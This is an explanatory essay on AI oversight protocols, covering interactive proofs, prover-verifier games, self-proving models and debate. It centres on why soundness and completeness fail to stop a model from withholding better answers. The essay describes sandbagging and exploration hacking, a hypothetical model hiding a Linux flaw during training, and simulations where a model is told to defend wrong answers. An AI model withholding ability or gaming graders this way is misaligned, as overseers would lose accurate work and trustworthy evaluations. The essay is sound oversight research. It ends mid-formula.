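# Soundness versus completeness in AI oversight protocols

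## What a grader can reject and what it can force

In an oversight protocol, a weak but trusted party checks the work of a more capable party that it has no reason to trust. In AI safety, the capable party is usually a language model, and the trusted one is a person, a test program or a smaller model. These protocols matter because models now write contracts, proofs and code that nobody has time to read line by line. Much of the theory draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that dates back to 1985. In an interactive proof, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes it, a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid. The verifier should accept valid statements and, with high probability, reject invalid ones.

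A protocol can be very good at rejecting wrong answers and still be unable to make a model give the best answer it can. Suppose a developer asks a model to speed up a program, and the model can write three correct rewrites, which run 2, 4 and 10 times as fast as the original. The developer checks the submission with a test suite that catches every bug and a timer that is always accurate, and the score is the speed-up. If the model submits the 4x rewrite, it passes the tests and correctly scores 4. Better tests or a better timer would not make the model submit the 10x rewrite.

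The model here is the prover, and the tests and timer together are the verifier, which people call a judge in debate and a grader in training. Developers often use a grader like this for reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The honest prover is a particular strategy, specified in a theorem, that follows the protocol and tries to convince the verifier of true claims. A trained model may or may not behave like the honest prover.

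### Which provers each property covers

It helps to treat each submission as a claim, such as "this program behaves like the original and runs 4 times as fast". Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, handle numerical tasks in the same way: the claim includes the proposed output, and an incorrect value makes it false. Write $L$ for the set of true claims, $V$ for the verifier and $P$ for a prover. Soundness is then

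$$\forall P,\ \forall x \notin L:\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ from } P] \le \varepsilon_s .$$

Whatever the prover does, a false claim gets through with probability at most $\varepsilon_s$. Protocol completeness is

$$\exists P^{*},\ \forall x \in L:\quad \Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ from } P^{*}] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c .$$

Here $P^{*}$ is the honest prover, and the verifier accepts every true claim from it, except with probability at most $\varepsilon_c$.

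The property that the speed-up example lacks has no settled name. "Elicitation completeness" will do. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models that training might produce, let $A_M(t)$ be the answers that model $M$ is able to give on task $t$, let $M(t)$ be the answer it does give, and let $q$ measure quality. Then

$$\forall M \in \mathcal{M},\ \forall t:\quad q(t, M(t)) \ \ge \max_{y \in A_M(t)} q(t, y) \;-\; \varepsilon .$$

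Every model that training might produce gives an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can give. (If the model samples its answers, this should hold with high probability.) If $\varepsilon$ is a speed-up of 0.5x, a model that can write the 10x rewrite has to deliver at least 9.5x. A model whose best rewrite is 4x satisfies the condition by delivering 4x.

Soundness covers every prover, protocol completeness covers one, and elicitation completeness covers all the models in $\mathcal{M}$. A statement about every prover remains true of any smaller group of provers, so soundness applies to whatever model comes out of training, including a hostile one. Some theorems give a weaker form of soundness. For instance, certain protocols of Chen and colleagues are sound only against cheating provers that run in polynomial time, though a real model presumably falls within that limit. Protocol completeness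 guarantees only that some good prover exists, which may not be true within a smaller group. If $\mathcal{M}$ does not contain the honest prover, protocol completeness implies nothing about any model that a developer could end up with.

The words "for all" in a completeness condition can obscure the fact that the condition doesn't make a model play the honest strategy. Debate is a protocol in which two models argue opposite sides before a verifier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines completeness for debate to mean that if the claim is true, then for all opponents $B'$, the debate between $A$ and $B'$ ends in acceptance with probability at least $c$. Here "for all" applies only to the opponent, while $A$ is fixed as the honest prover. The soundness condition instead fixes $B$ and lets $A'$ be anything. *When Honesty is Not Enough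 in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the completeness result more explicitly, as the existence of a strategy for $A$ that wins with probability at least 2/3 against every opposing strategy.

Completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier, and Shu and colleagues measured how far current models fall short of such a prover. They built 100 test cases in which the claim is always true and the agent has to prove it to a formal verifier. The verifier's completeness error is at most one in ten billion and its soundness error at most about one in eight million, so an honest prover would pass essentially every case. Each case was included only after a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had completed the proof within the time limit when given the problem's hidden structure and a reference solution. Agents built on ten frontier models passed between 22 and 62 of the 100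 cases. The agents do not seem to have been withholding proofs, since each had ten minutes and 44% of Sol's failed runs on the multi-round cases involved errors with the protocol or the tools. Whatever the reason, they passed far fewer cases than the completeness guarantee shows is possible.

### One word for two properties

Authors use "completeness" both for the theorem's property and for something much closer to elicitation, which causes a good deal of confusion. A reader who learns that a protocol is "sound and complete" may well conclude that a model under the protocol will give right answers, but that does not follow if "complete" has the theorem's meaning.

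Two papers on the same training method show the split in print. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained language models to write solutions that a smaller model could check. Their completeness condition has two parts: on every problem $x$, the helpful prover's solution $\pi(x)$ is correct, and the verifier gives it full marks,

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1 .$$

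Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put an arrow where Kirchner and colleagues have an equals sign:

$$\forall x:\quad \mathrm{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ v(x, \pi(x)) = 1 .$$

Kim and Lee note that their definition of completeness differs from the older one, which they complain "mixes it up with correctness". The complaint is fair if the aim is to describe checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs on the others. But their condition covers only what happens to a correct solution once the prover has given it. A prover that answers every problem wrongly satisfies it, because the "if" part never holds. This is no flaw in their scheme, since they train a separate model for correctness. However, their "completeness" gives no reason to expect correct answers.

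The condition of Kirchner and colleagues is stronger but still falls short of elicitation completeness. It describes one helpful prover, not every model that training might produce. It also treats correctness as yes or no, counting a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. This hardly matters on grade-school mathematics, their test bed, because nothing improves on the right answer, but it matters a great deal on the speed-up task. If "correct" means that the program passes the tests and runs faster than before, the 4x rewrite is correct, the verifier accepts it, and the condition holds even though the prover never writes the 10x rewrite.

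Soundness cannot close the gap either, because it does not rank true claims. "This rewrite is 4 times as fast" and "this rewrite is 10 times as fast" are both true of the programs they describe, and the model chooses between them. Holland and colleagues describe the same freedom in debate, where a correct verdict still lets the debaters decide which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, though they worry about what else a debater might convey through those choices.

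### Wrong rejections and missing answers

A good answer can fail to reach the developer in two ways. A faulty test can reject the model's 10x rewrite, or the model can fail to submit it. The first is a verifier error, which the developer can find by auditing rejected submissions and fix by repairing the test. The audit can't find the second because the model never submitted the rewrite.

Protocol completeness limits the verifier's wrong rejections. *Trust but Verify* (2026) states that when a language model does the checking, completeness requires that an honest prover with genuine knowledge can convince the verifier. Spurious rejections violate this requirement, and they become more likely when the verifier works near the edge of its competence. Even if a developer eliminated both spurious rejections and false acceptances, the model could keep submitting the 4x rewrite, because that submission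 counts as neither kind of error.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, keep both kinds of failure in a single formula. In their protocol a person questions a language model about a claim over a number of rounds, and accepts once enough checks have passed. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the model responds adequately in round $i$, and $c_i$ the probability that the person carries out the check correctly. Provided the person can reach the acceptance threshold in time, a true claim wins acceptance with probability at least

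$$\prod_i a_i\, c_i .$$

Ten rounds with $a_i = 0.98$ and $c_i = 0.97$ give about 0.60, so small lapses on either side compound quickly. The bound on false claims, by contrast, holds whatever strategy the model uses. If there are limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level.

Withholding enters the theorem through the $a_i$, which are assumed rather than proved, so the guarantee about true claims applies only to an honest model. If a model has the detail that the person asked for and chooses not to supply it, $a_i$ is zero for that round. The whole product is then zero, and so is the theorem's lower bound on the probability of acceptance. The limit on false acceptances does not change.

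Requiring the model to claim that no faster rewrite exists would not bring withholding under soundness, because a test suite and a timer can't verify that claim. A model that holds the 10x program would have to lie to submit the 4x one, and a sound verifier would reject the lie. But the tests and timer check only the submitted program, and the claim is about all other programs. The quickest refutation would be the 10x program itself, which only the model has. Weakening the claim to "this is the fastest rewrite I can write" makes it a claim about the model's abilities, which a timer does not measure. Even if a verifier caught the lie, it could only reject the submission, and the developer still would not have the 10x program.

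A model whose real limit is 4x sends the same file as the model that is holding back, so a verifier that judges only what it receives cannot penalise one without penalising the other. It can offer more for a better answer, and the timer already does this by giving 10 points for a 10x rewrite and 4 for a 4x one. Whether that offer has any effect depends on why the model didn't submit a 10x rewrite.

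### "Cannot" and "will not"

Withholding means having a valid or better answer and not giving it, whether or not this is deliberate. A model might hide the 10x rewrite on purpose, or it might have learned to stop at the first version that passes the tests.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a task or test. Exploration hacking is narrower still. Jang, Falck and colleagues define it in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) as strategically altering one's exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result of the training. In the simplest case, the model avoids certain behaviour so that training never reinforces it. This can work because the usual training is on-policy, meaning that the algorithm updates the model only on outputs that the model itself has produced and the grader has scored. If the model never produces the 10x rewrite, the grader never awards the 10 points for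 it.

All of this assumes that the model could have done better, which Jang and colleagues try to define formally. Their definition has two conditions. The first is that the model produces the desired behaviour with extremely low probability on some non-negligible part of the training tasks. The second is that it has the latent ability to produce that behaviour, as shown by either a similar prompt that brings it out or a model with only slightly different weights that displays it. For the speed-up task, this might mean that rewording the request yields the 10x program. If no rewording and no small change to the weights ever yields it, the model probably cannot write it. Jang and colleagues offer these tests as possible heuristics and ask for improvements. One weakness is that neither condition mentions intent, although the informal definition does, so a model that underperforms only out of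 habit could meet both.

The speed-up case also shows why a developer might not think to check for under-exploration. Jang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In complete under-exploration, the model avoids high-reward behaviour altogether and the reward curve stays flat. In partial under-exploration, reward grows, but the model steers towards a result well below the best available. A model that went from a 2x to a 4x speed-up over a training run and stopped there would produce a rising reward curve, so the training would appear to have worked.

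A model that will not try something during training can end up unable to do it. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes models that hide abilities they already have from models that deliberately fail to learn new ones. Suppose a model does not know which of ten plausible approaches to a problem is best, picks one arbitrarily and never tries the others. Training then never reveals what the other nine would have achieved. If one of them was better, the model cannot give the better answer, yet it still satisfies the definition of elicitation completeness above, because that definition compares a model only with what it can do now. Ruling this out requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that a model in training is not forgoing substantial reward from behaviour it has not tried.

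Redwood Research considers deliberate failure to learn the lesser worry, because a model that doesn't know which actions earn high rewards will have trouble not finding them by accident. The harder case is a model that knows exactly what to avoid. In their example, a model learning from kernel code comes across an unpatched flaw in Linux and wants to save it for later use. Its developers then train it to break into Linux machines, rewarding each success. As long as the model reliably never mentions the flaw, the training does not change this behavior, however accurately the grader scores the attempts the model does make.

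## One prover and one verifier: interactive proofs

Two papers at a computer science conference in May 1985 introduced interactive proofs, one by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff and the other by László Babai. The verifier of an ordinary proof reads what the prover has written, while the verifier in an interactive proof also asks randomly chosen questions and tolerates a tiny probability of error.

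These changes let a weak verifier check far more than it could by reading alone. By 1990, work ending in a theorem of Adi Shamir had shown that a fast verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. (Here "fast" and "modest" mean that time and memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) In the lecture slides *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) describes the theorem as covering "any problem you could dream of solving". But the theorem assumes a prover that tries to convince the verifier, and a small example shows what happens without one.

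### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by handing over the relabelling. Showing that they are not isomorphic looks much harder, since two graphs with 100 points each have about $10^{158}$ possible relabellings to rule out. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a protocol that lets a prover do this in a few short messages.

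The prover claims that graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$ are not isomorphic. Each round then has three steps:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to pick $G_0$ or $G_1$.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result, $H$, to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs $H$ came from, and passes the round if it is right.

If the claim is true, $H$ matches only one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can always tell which. If the claim is false, a random shuffle of $G_0$ and a random shuffle of $G_1$ have the same distribution, so $H$ carries no information about the coin, and any prover, however powerful, is right with probability 1/2. The verifier accepts only if the prover passes every round, so it accepts a false claim after $k$ rounds with probability $2^{-k}$, or 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds. The verifier can do this without comparing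 the graphs itself, as long as it remembers its coin tosses and keeps them secret.

Suppose the graphs are different and the prover can tell them apart, but it answers each round by tossing a coin. It passes all 20 rounds about one time in a million, so the verifier almost certainly rejects a true claim. This violates neither soundness nor protocol completeness. Soundness only limits the acceptance of false claims, and protocol completeness only requires that some prover could convince the verifier, as this one could have by answering correctly.

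The verifier can't tell from wrong answers whether the graphs are isomorphic or the prover is guessing. On isomorphic graphs, every prover is right half the time, whatever it does. A capable prover that guesses on non-isomorphic graphs produces the same pattern of right and wrong answers. To distinguish the two cases, the verifier would have to compare the graphs itself, which it can't do.

A prover that holds back by answering wrongly in every round would still reveal that the graphs differ, because 20 wrong answers in a row on isomorphic graphs are as unlikely as 20 right ones. The verifier could treat either result as proof that the graphs differ, which would raise the error to about two in a million. The same reasoning catches a model that scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test, but neither method detects random guessing.

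A rejection therefore means only that the prover failed to convince the verifier. Zhang and colleagues note that in their protocol, where a person questions a language model, a claim is rejected when the person does not accept it, which does not show that the claim is false. They suggest that the interface could report why the review ended, such as a failed check or a lack of remaining rounds. That would help users who might otherwise read "rejected" as "wrong", though it wouldn't show whether the model could have done better.

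### What the verifier can infer from silence

How much a verifier can infer from a missing proof depends on whether the opposite claim also has a proof. For example, a verifier may ask whether a program has a correct rewrite that runs 10 times as fast. If one exists, the prover can send it as a witness, and the verifier can check it with good tests and a timer. If none exists, the prover usually has no short proof to send. A truthful prover would then stay silent, so the verifier can't tell it apart from a prover that is hiding a rewrite.

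For other yes-or-no questions, either answer would have a proof if it were true. One example is whether 8,633 has a divisor between 2 and 50. The factorisation 89 × 97 proves that it doesn't, since the verifier can do the multiplication and check that both factors are prime. If the range went up to 90, the same factorisation would prove that it does. A prover with the factorisation can always prove the correct answer, so a prover that offers no proof either doesn't have the factorisation or won't share it.

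The verifier can't tell those two explanations apart from the protocol alone. What it already knows about the prover's abilities makes inability hard to believe for a four-digit number, but the natural explanation for a number with a thousand digits.

The graph problem also has a proof for each possible answer, so the verifier can let the prover choose which one to give. If the prover says "isomorphic", it must supply the relabelling, and if it says "not isomorphic", it must pass the 20 rounds. A prover that guesses now leaves the verifier with no proof of either answer. This is better than the original version, where a careless verifier might have concluded that the graphs were isomorphic, but the verifier still doesn't learn the answer.

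Shamir's theorem implies that whenever a claim has an interactive proof, its negation has one too, because a computation with limited memory can output "no" as easily as "yes". However, the honest prover may need an astronomically long computation to give the proof, so when a prover gives no proof on a hard problem, a good explanation is still that it couldn't compute one.

Provers can also have ordinary commercial reasons not to take part. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) warns that companies that train models on data their customers cannot see may be unwilling to go through an interactive proof more than once, if at all. It proposes certificates that do not require the prover and verifier to be online at the same time. This makes cooperation easier, but if a supplier issues no certificate, its customers still cannot tell why.

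### Proving that an answer is the best

The claim "no faster rewrite exists" is true or false regardless of who makes it. If the program's length, running time and input size are limited, a computer could settle the claim by trying every program on every input, reusing the same memory each time. Shamir's theorem then implies that the claim has an interactive proof. But a 1,000-byte file has $2^{8000}$ possible contents, and an honest prover would have to search through them unless it had some special insight. Without those limits, no general method can even decide whether two programs always behave alike.

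An interactive proof starts from a fixed set of true claims, but "I can write no faster one" is true of some provers and false of others. Neither a timer nor questions to the model can verify it. Suppose a protocol accepts the claim from a model that really can't beat 4x. A stronger model could send the same messages, and the verifier would accept the claim from it too, even though the claim would then be false. So a verifier that sees only messages cannot both accept honest weak models and reject strong ones that pretend to be weak.

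The argument assumes that the stronger model can imitate the weaker one, which seems safe in most cases. It does not rule out proofs in the other direction. In a cryptographic proof of knowledge, a prover shows that it has something, such as a secret key. This is possible because a prover without the key cannot imitate one that has it.

A developer who holds the model's weights can examine the model as well as its messages. The claim could then become "no prompt of up to 1,000 words makes this model produce a faster rewrite", which is at least about a fixed object. But there are far too many such prompts to try, so the developer would need another way to search for the missing ability.

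If the developer refused every answer that came without a proof of optimality, a model that submitted its 4x rewrite and hid the 10x one would fail, but so would almost everyone else. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way of multiplying large matrices that was faster than the schoolbook method, and mathematicians have improved on it many times since. Strassen's method would have failed this test, and so would each improvement that a later one overtook. The 10x rewrite would probably fail too. The rule would also put little pressure on a withholding model, which could truthfully report that it had no proof of optimality.

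A softer rule works where someone can prove a good upper limit on what is achievable. Suppose the original program takes 60 seconds and just reading its input takes 5. No rewrite can be more than 12 times as fast. A developer who demands at least 80% of that limit, or 9.6x, would accept the 10x rewrite and reject the 4x one. But if a model can't do better than 4x, the developer rejects everything it submits and loses a useful program. For most software, nobody has a limit this close to what is achievable.

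Machine learning theory has a protocol in which near-optimality is itself the claim. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), the verifier wants a rule that predicts labels $f$ well. It sends the prover a set of labelled examples, and the prover returns a rule from an agreed class $\mathcal{H}$ that is supposed to be nearly the best in the class on those examples. Let $h$ be the verifier's final output, with $\bot$ standing for rejection, and let $\mathrm{dist}$ measure how often a rule is wrong. Whatever the prover does,

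$$\Pr\big[h \neq \bot \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{dist}(h,f) > \mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{H},f) + \epsilon\big] \le \delta .$$

Here $\mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{H},f)$ is the error of the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 10% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 2%, the verifier accepts a rule that is wrong 15% of the time with probability at most $\delta$. Soundness rules out second-best answers in this protocol because the claim includes a comparison with the best rule in the agreed class. A prover can still withhold a better rule that lies outside it, or cause a rejection by sending nothing useful.

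A few problems have cheap proofs of optimality. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It divides both numbers, and

$$18 = 4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 .$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the right-hand side and therefore 18, so no common divisor is larger. A prover that offered 6, which is also a common divisor, could not write a matching equation, because every such combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. For this problem, a verifier that requires the equation will accept only the greatest common divisor, and will not have to reject that answer for lack of an equation.

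### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to compute greatest common divisors as a test case and then prove to a fixed verification program that its answers were correct. They call such a model self-proving.

Their definition concerns the trained model rather than an ideal prover. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the questions come from, and let the model $P_\theta$ answer question $x$ with $y$. The model is $\beta$-self-proving if

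$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu,\ y \sim P_\theta(x)}\big[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P_\theta\big] \ \ge \ \beta .$$

If the verifier's soundness error is $s$, a model that convinces the verifier with probability $\beta$ answers correctly with probability at least $\beta - s$. For example, if the verifier's soundness error is one in a million, a model that convinces it 95% of the time is right at least 94.9999% of the time.

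Protocol completeness gives no such figure. Amit and colleagues point out that classical proof systems don't guarantee that an "almost honest" prover can convince the verifier, and we can't expect a trained model to match the honest prover exactly. They therefore require the model to succeed only on average over the questions, but still require soundness for every question and every prover.

This moves closer to elicitation completeness, since it describes a model that someone actually has. But it still measures what the model does without comparing that to what it could do. A model that proves 60% of its answers is 0.6-self-proving whether it is weak or holding back. When the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues advise the user to generate another or find a better model. This is sensible if the model makes random mistakes, but a model that is holding back can do so again on the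 next attempt.

For simplicity, the main definition also assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, which rules out second-best answers. Amit and colleagues sketch an extension in which an answer counts as correct if its error falls below some threshold. This extension would cover the speed-up task, but it would also introduce the problem of withholding. With a threshold of 3x, the 4x and 10x rewrites would both count as correct, so a prover could withhold the faster one.

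They propose two ways to train a self-proving model. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate records of an honest prover's conversations with the verifier. Paradise gives a theorem showing that this succeeds under certain assumptions. One is that some setting of the model's parameters comes close to reproducing the honest prover, which protocol completeness does not guarantee. The developer also needs the honest prover's transcripts before training. That is feasible for arithmetic, but for the speed-up task it would mean already having the 10x rewrites.

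The other method is Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback. The model interacts with the verifier, and training reinforces only the conversations that end in acceptance. Amit and colleagues regard the now common reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of this idea. This method needs no honest prover, but because it trains on-policy, it leaves room for exploration hacking.

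### Computations that depend on human judgement

The classical theorems assume that the verifier has a complete mathematical description of the computation. Many tasks for AI models include steps that nobody can describe this way, such as deciding whether a contract clause is acceptable. Theorists represent such a step as a query to an oracle, a source of answers that the computation can consult but not inspect. Shamir's theorem does not hold for computations with arbitrary oracles. Adding a second, competing prover solves this problem, and Chen and colleagues ask whether a single prover can be enough.

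Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. Suppose a computation makes many queries to an oracle whose answers are random, and its result depends on every answer being right. The verifier would have to check all the answers, which is the work the protocol is meant to save.

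Chen and colleagues get around this with either of two conditions. One is robustness: the result must stay the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. In the simplest version of their protocol, the prover runs the computation, lists every query and answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to the list. It then proves that the computation, run with those answers, gives the claimed result. Finally, the verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle itself. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries are false, the chance that the sample misses them all is at most

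$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 0.14 .$$

If a review involves 10,000 human judgements and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the verifier needs only 200 of them. Sampling 1,400 would bring the chance of a miss below one in a million.

The saving depends heavily on the question. "Are at least 90% of the clauses acceptable?" is robust as long as contracts never fall close to 90%. "Is every clause acceptable?" is not robust, because one bad clause out of 10,000 changes the result, and a sample of 200 would miss it 98% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. This doesn't solve the problem for the contract. With three opinions on each clause there are 30,000 answers, and changing two of them can still flip the result. The computation is then robust only for $\varepsilon$ below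 1 in 15,000, so the verifier would have to sample more than 30,000 answers. Chen and colleagues fairly reply that a result that depends on a single fallible judgement was never very meaningful. They list which realistic tasks are robust as an open question.

Their other condition is that the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial encoding all the queries and another encoding all the answers, and the verifier checks that they fit the oracle at a single random point. One check is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most $D$ agree at no more than $D$ points. If $D$ is a trillion and the verifier picks from $2^{128}$ points, a false list of answers passes with probability of about 3 in $10^{27}$. But the random point will almost never correspond to a real question. A database can be extended to give answers at such points, but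 a person who judges contracts can't answer there.

When either condition holds, a prover's failure to give a proof is fairly informative. Reversing the output of a robust computation leaves it robust, so both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs, and an honest prover can produce them in a reasonable amount of computing time. A model with enough computing power to do the task should therefore usually be able to prove the result, although the agents that Shu and colleagues tested often failed because of errors with the protocol or the tools.

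Second-best answers cannot arise either, because the verifier already has a description of the computation and the computation has only one result. This gives a developer a limited guarantee about the speed-up task. "Test these 1,000 candidate rewrites and return the fastest correct one" describes a computation, and a prover can show that it returned the right candidate. The guarantee does not cover a 10x rewrite outside the 1,000. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the harder case of tasks for which the verifier has no description of the computation because nobody knows how to do them. Finding the best rewrite a model can think of is one of these tasks.

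### When the verifier is a person

In the protocols so far, the verifier carries out every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes, and in their protocol a single failed check ends the review.

As before, $a$ is the chance that an honest model responds adequately in a round, and $c$ is the chance that the person carries out the check correctly. The bound on false claims also needs $q$, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check which the person does carry out correctly. With the same values in each of $n$ rounds, the product for true claims becomes $(ac)^n$. A false claim from any model passes all $n$ checks with probability at most

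$$\big(1 - c\,(1-q)\big)^n .$$

The model's reliability $a$ appears only in the bound for true claims. The meaning of "five rounds at 0.9" therefore depends on which probability is 0.9. The figures below assume that $q$ is 1/2 and that the person accepts only after five passes.

| Adequate responses ($a$) | Correct checks ($c$) | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most |
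|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 59% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 59% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 35% | 5.0% |
| 0 in one round, 1 in the rest | 1 | 0% | 3.1% |

The last row describes a model that answers four questions perfectly and withholds the fifth answer.

Weak checks leave almost no guarantee that a true claim will be accepted, even when the model is honest. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser tests a conference schedule for clashes by picking one of 100 requirements at random in each round. With $c = 0.9$, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to hold false acceptances to 5%. With that many checks, the lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim, even from a perfect model, is far below one in a trillion. The guarantee is much better with a stronger check, such as testing a claimed matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results,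 which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With $a = 0.99$ and $c$ slightly above that, five such checks accept a true claim at least 91% of the time and a false one at most 3.3% of the time. These values of $a$ and $c$ are assumptions, since nobody has yet measured them with human reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol does not elicit latent knowledge. They also ran simulations in which a second language model played the verifier. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong first answers unchanged, and failed to accept about a third of the right ones unchanged. The verifier used its own judgement instead of the checks that the theorems require, so these rates do not test the theorems' bounds.

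Two further simulations come close to testing a prover that has a valid answer and does not give it. Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 questions and told it to defend a wrong one. In one version, they also told it that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. They did not tell Haiku, the verifier, about either instruction. Of the 396 runs across the two versions, 366 (92%) ended in rejection of the wrong answer, including four that failed because of formatting errors. Sonnet followed its instructions and never switched to the correct answer, so the verifier never obtained it, even when it rejected the wrong one.

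## Two competing models: AI safety via debate

A verifier that questions a single model has no other source to consult when the model defends a wrong answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model of similar ability and making the two compete for a human judge's approval. Each model then gains by exposing the other's mistakes and by giving a better answer.

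### The 2018 proposal

Both models see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the model that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the opening answers without running the rest of the debate.

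In one example from Irving and colleagues, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear every argument about every destination, because the debate follows a single line of objections and replies. If the judge can rank any two destinations, two moves are enough. Alice can then win only by naming the best destination, since Bob would otherwise name a better one.

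To show how far this goes in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast algorithm $H$. Alice and Bob take turns making statements $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ about a question $q$, and Alice has a winning strategy exactly when

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \cdots\quad H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1 .$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good next statement, and so on until $H$ decides in her favour. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Shamir's theorem covers the same class with a single prover, but the method for debate is much simpler.

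Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 100, and Alice claims 26 when there are 25. She must say how many lie below 50 and how many above, and if her two figures add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half and Alice splits it again. After about seven rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 91, which Alice has to call prime. The judge checks that number and a few sums. A debate about the number of primes below $2^{100}$ would take only about 100 rounds. If Alice tells the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

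The theorem describes optimal play, but trained models may not play optimally. Irving and colleagues base their argument on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. They hope that, if the claim is true, both models try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium. They also hope that models at equilibrium are about as strong as models trained without safety measures. The second hope is close to elicitation completeness, but the paper has no theorem to support it.

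Their one experiment does not test it either. Two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of the debates. But Irving and colleagues decided in advance which program would be honest, and both programs searched for winning moves. The result shows that the truth has an advantage when a debater does its best to argue for it.

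### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem allows debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to win. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of time, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The protocol treats human judgement as an oracle. The models predict what a person would say, while the verifier asks real people very few questions, however long the computation is.

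The protocol relies on cross-examination, which here means that the verifier and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater and need not read everything it has written. Suppose debater A claims that a computation ends in "yes" and debater B disputes this:

1. A writes out every step of the computation, including its predictions of human judgements.
2. B names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step depends on.
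3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking a person if the step involves a judgement. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

If A's claim is true and A has written out the computation correctly, every step B could name will pass. If the claim is false, any record that ends in "yes" must contain a wrong step, and B can find one by running the computation.

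Random sampling would probably miss the one bad clause among the contract's 10,000. In a debate, an honest B points to that clause, so the verifier only has to ask about it.

People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to uncertain judgements. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude those with clear flaws. A might predict that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a study. If B challenges this, the verifier polls human raters, and A wins if the result is close enough to its prediction. A true claim now wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap.

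The size of the poll depends on $K$, which measures how strongly small errors in the predicted judgements affect the final result. For a fixed $K$, the poll does not grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be large. With $K = 1$, the verifier takes about 20 million samples of one disputed judgement under the published formula. The constants were presumably chosen to suit the proof, and it may be possible to reduce them a great deal.

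A follow-up by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counts how many bits the verifier must read. If a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the verifier needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

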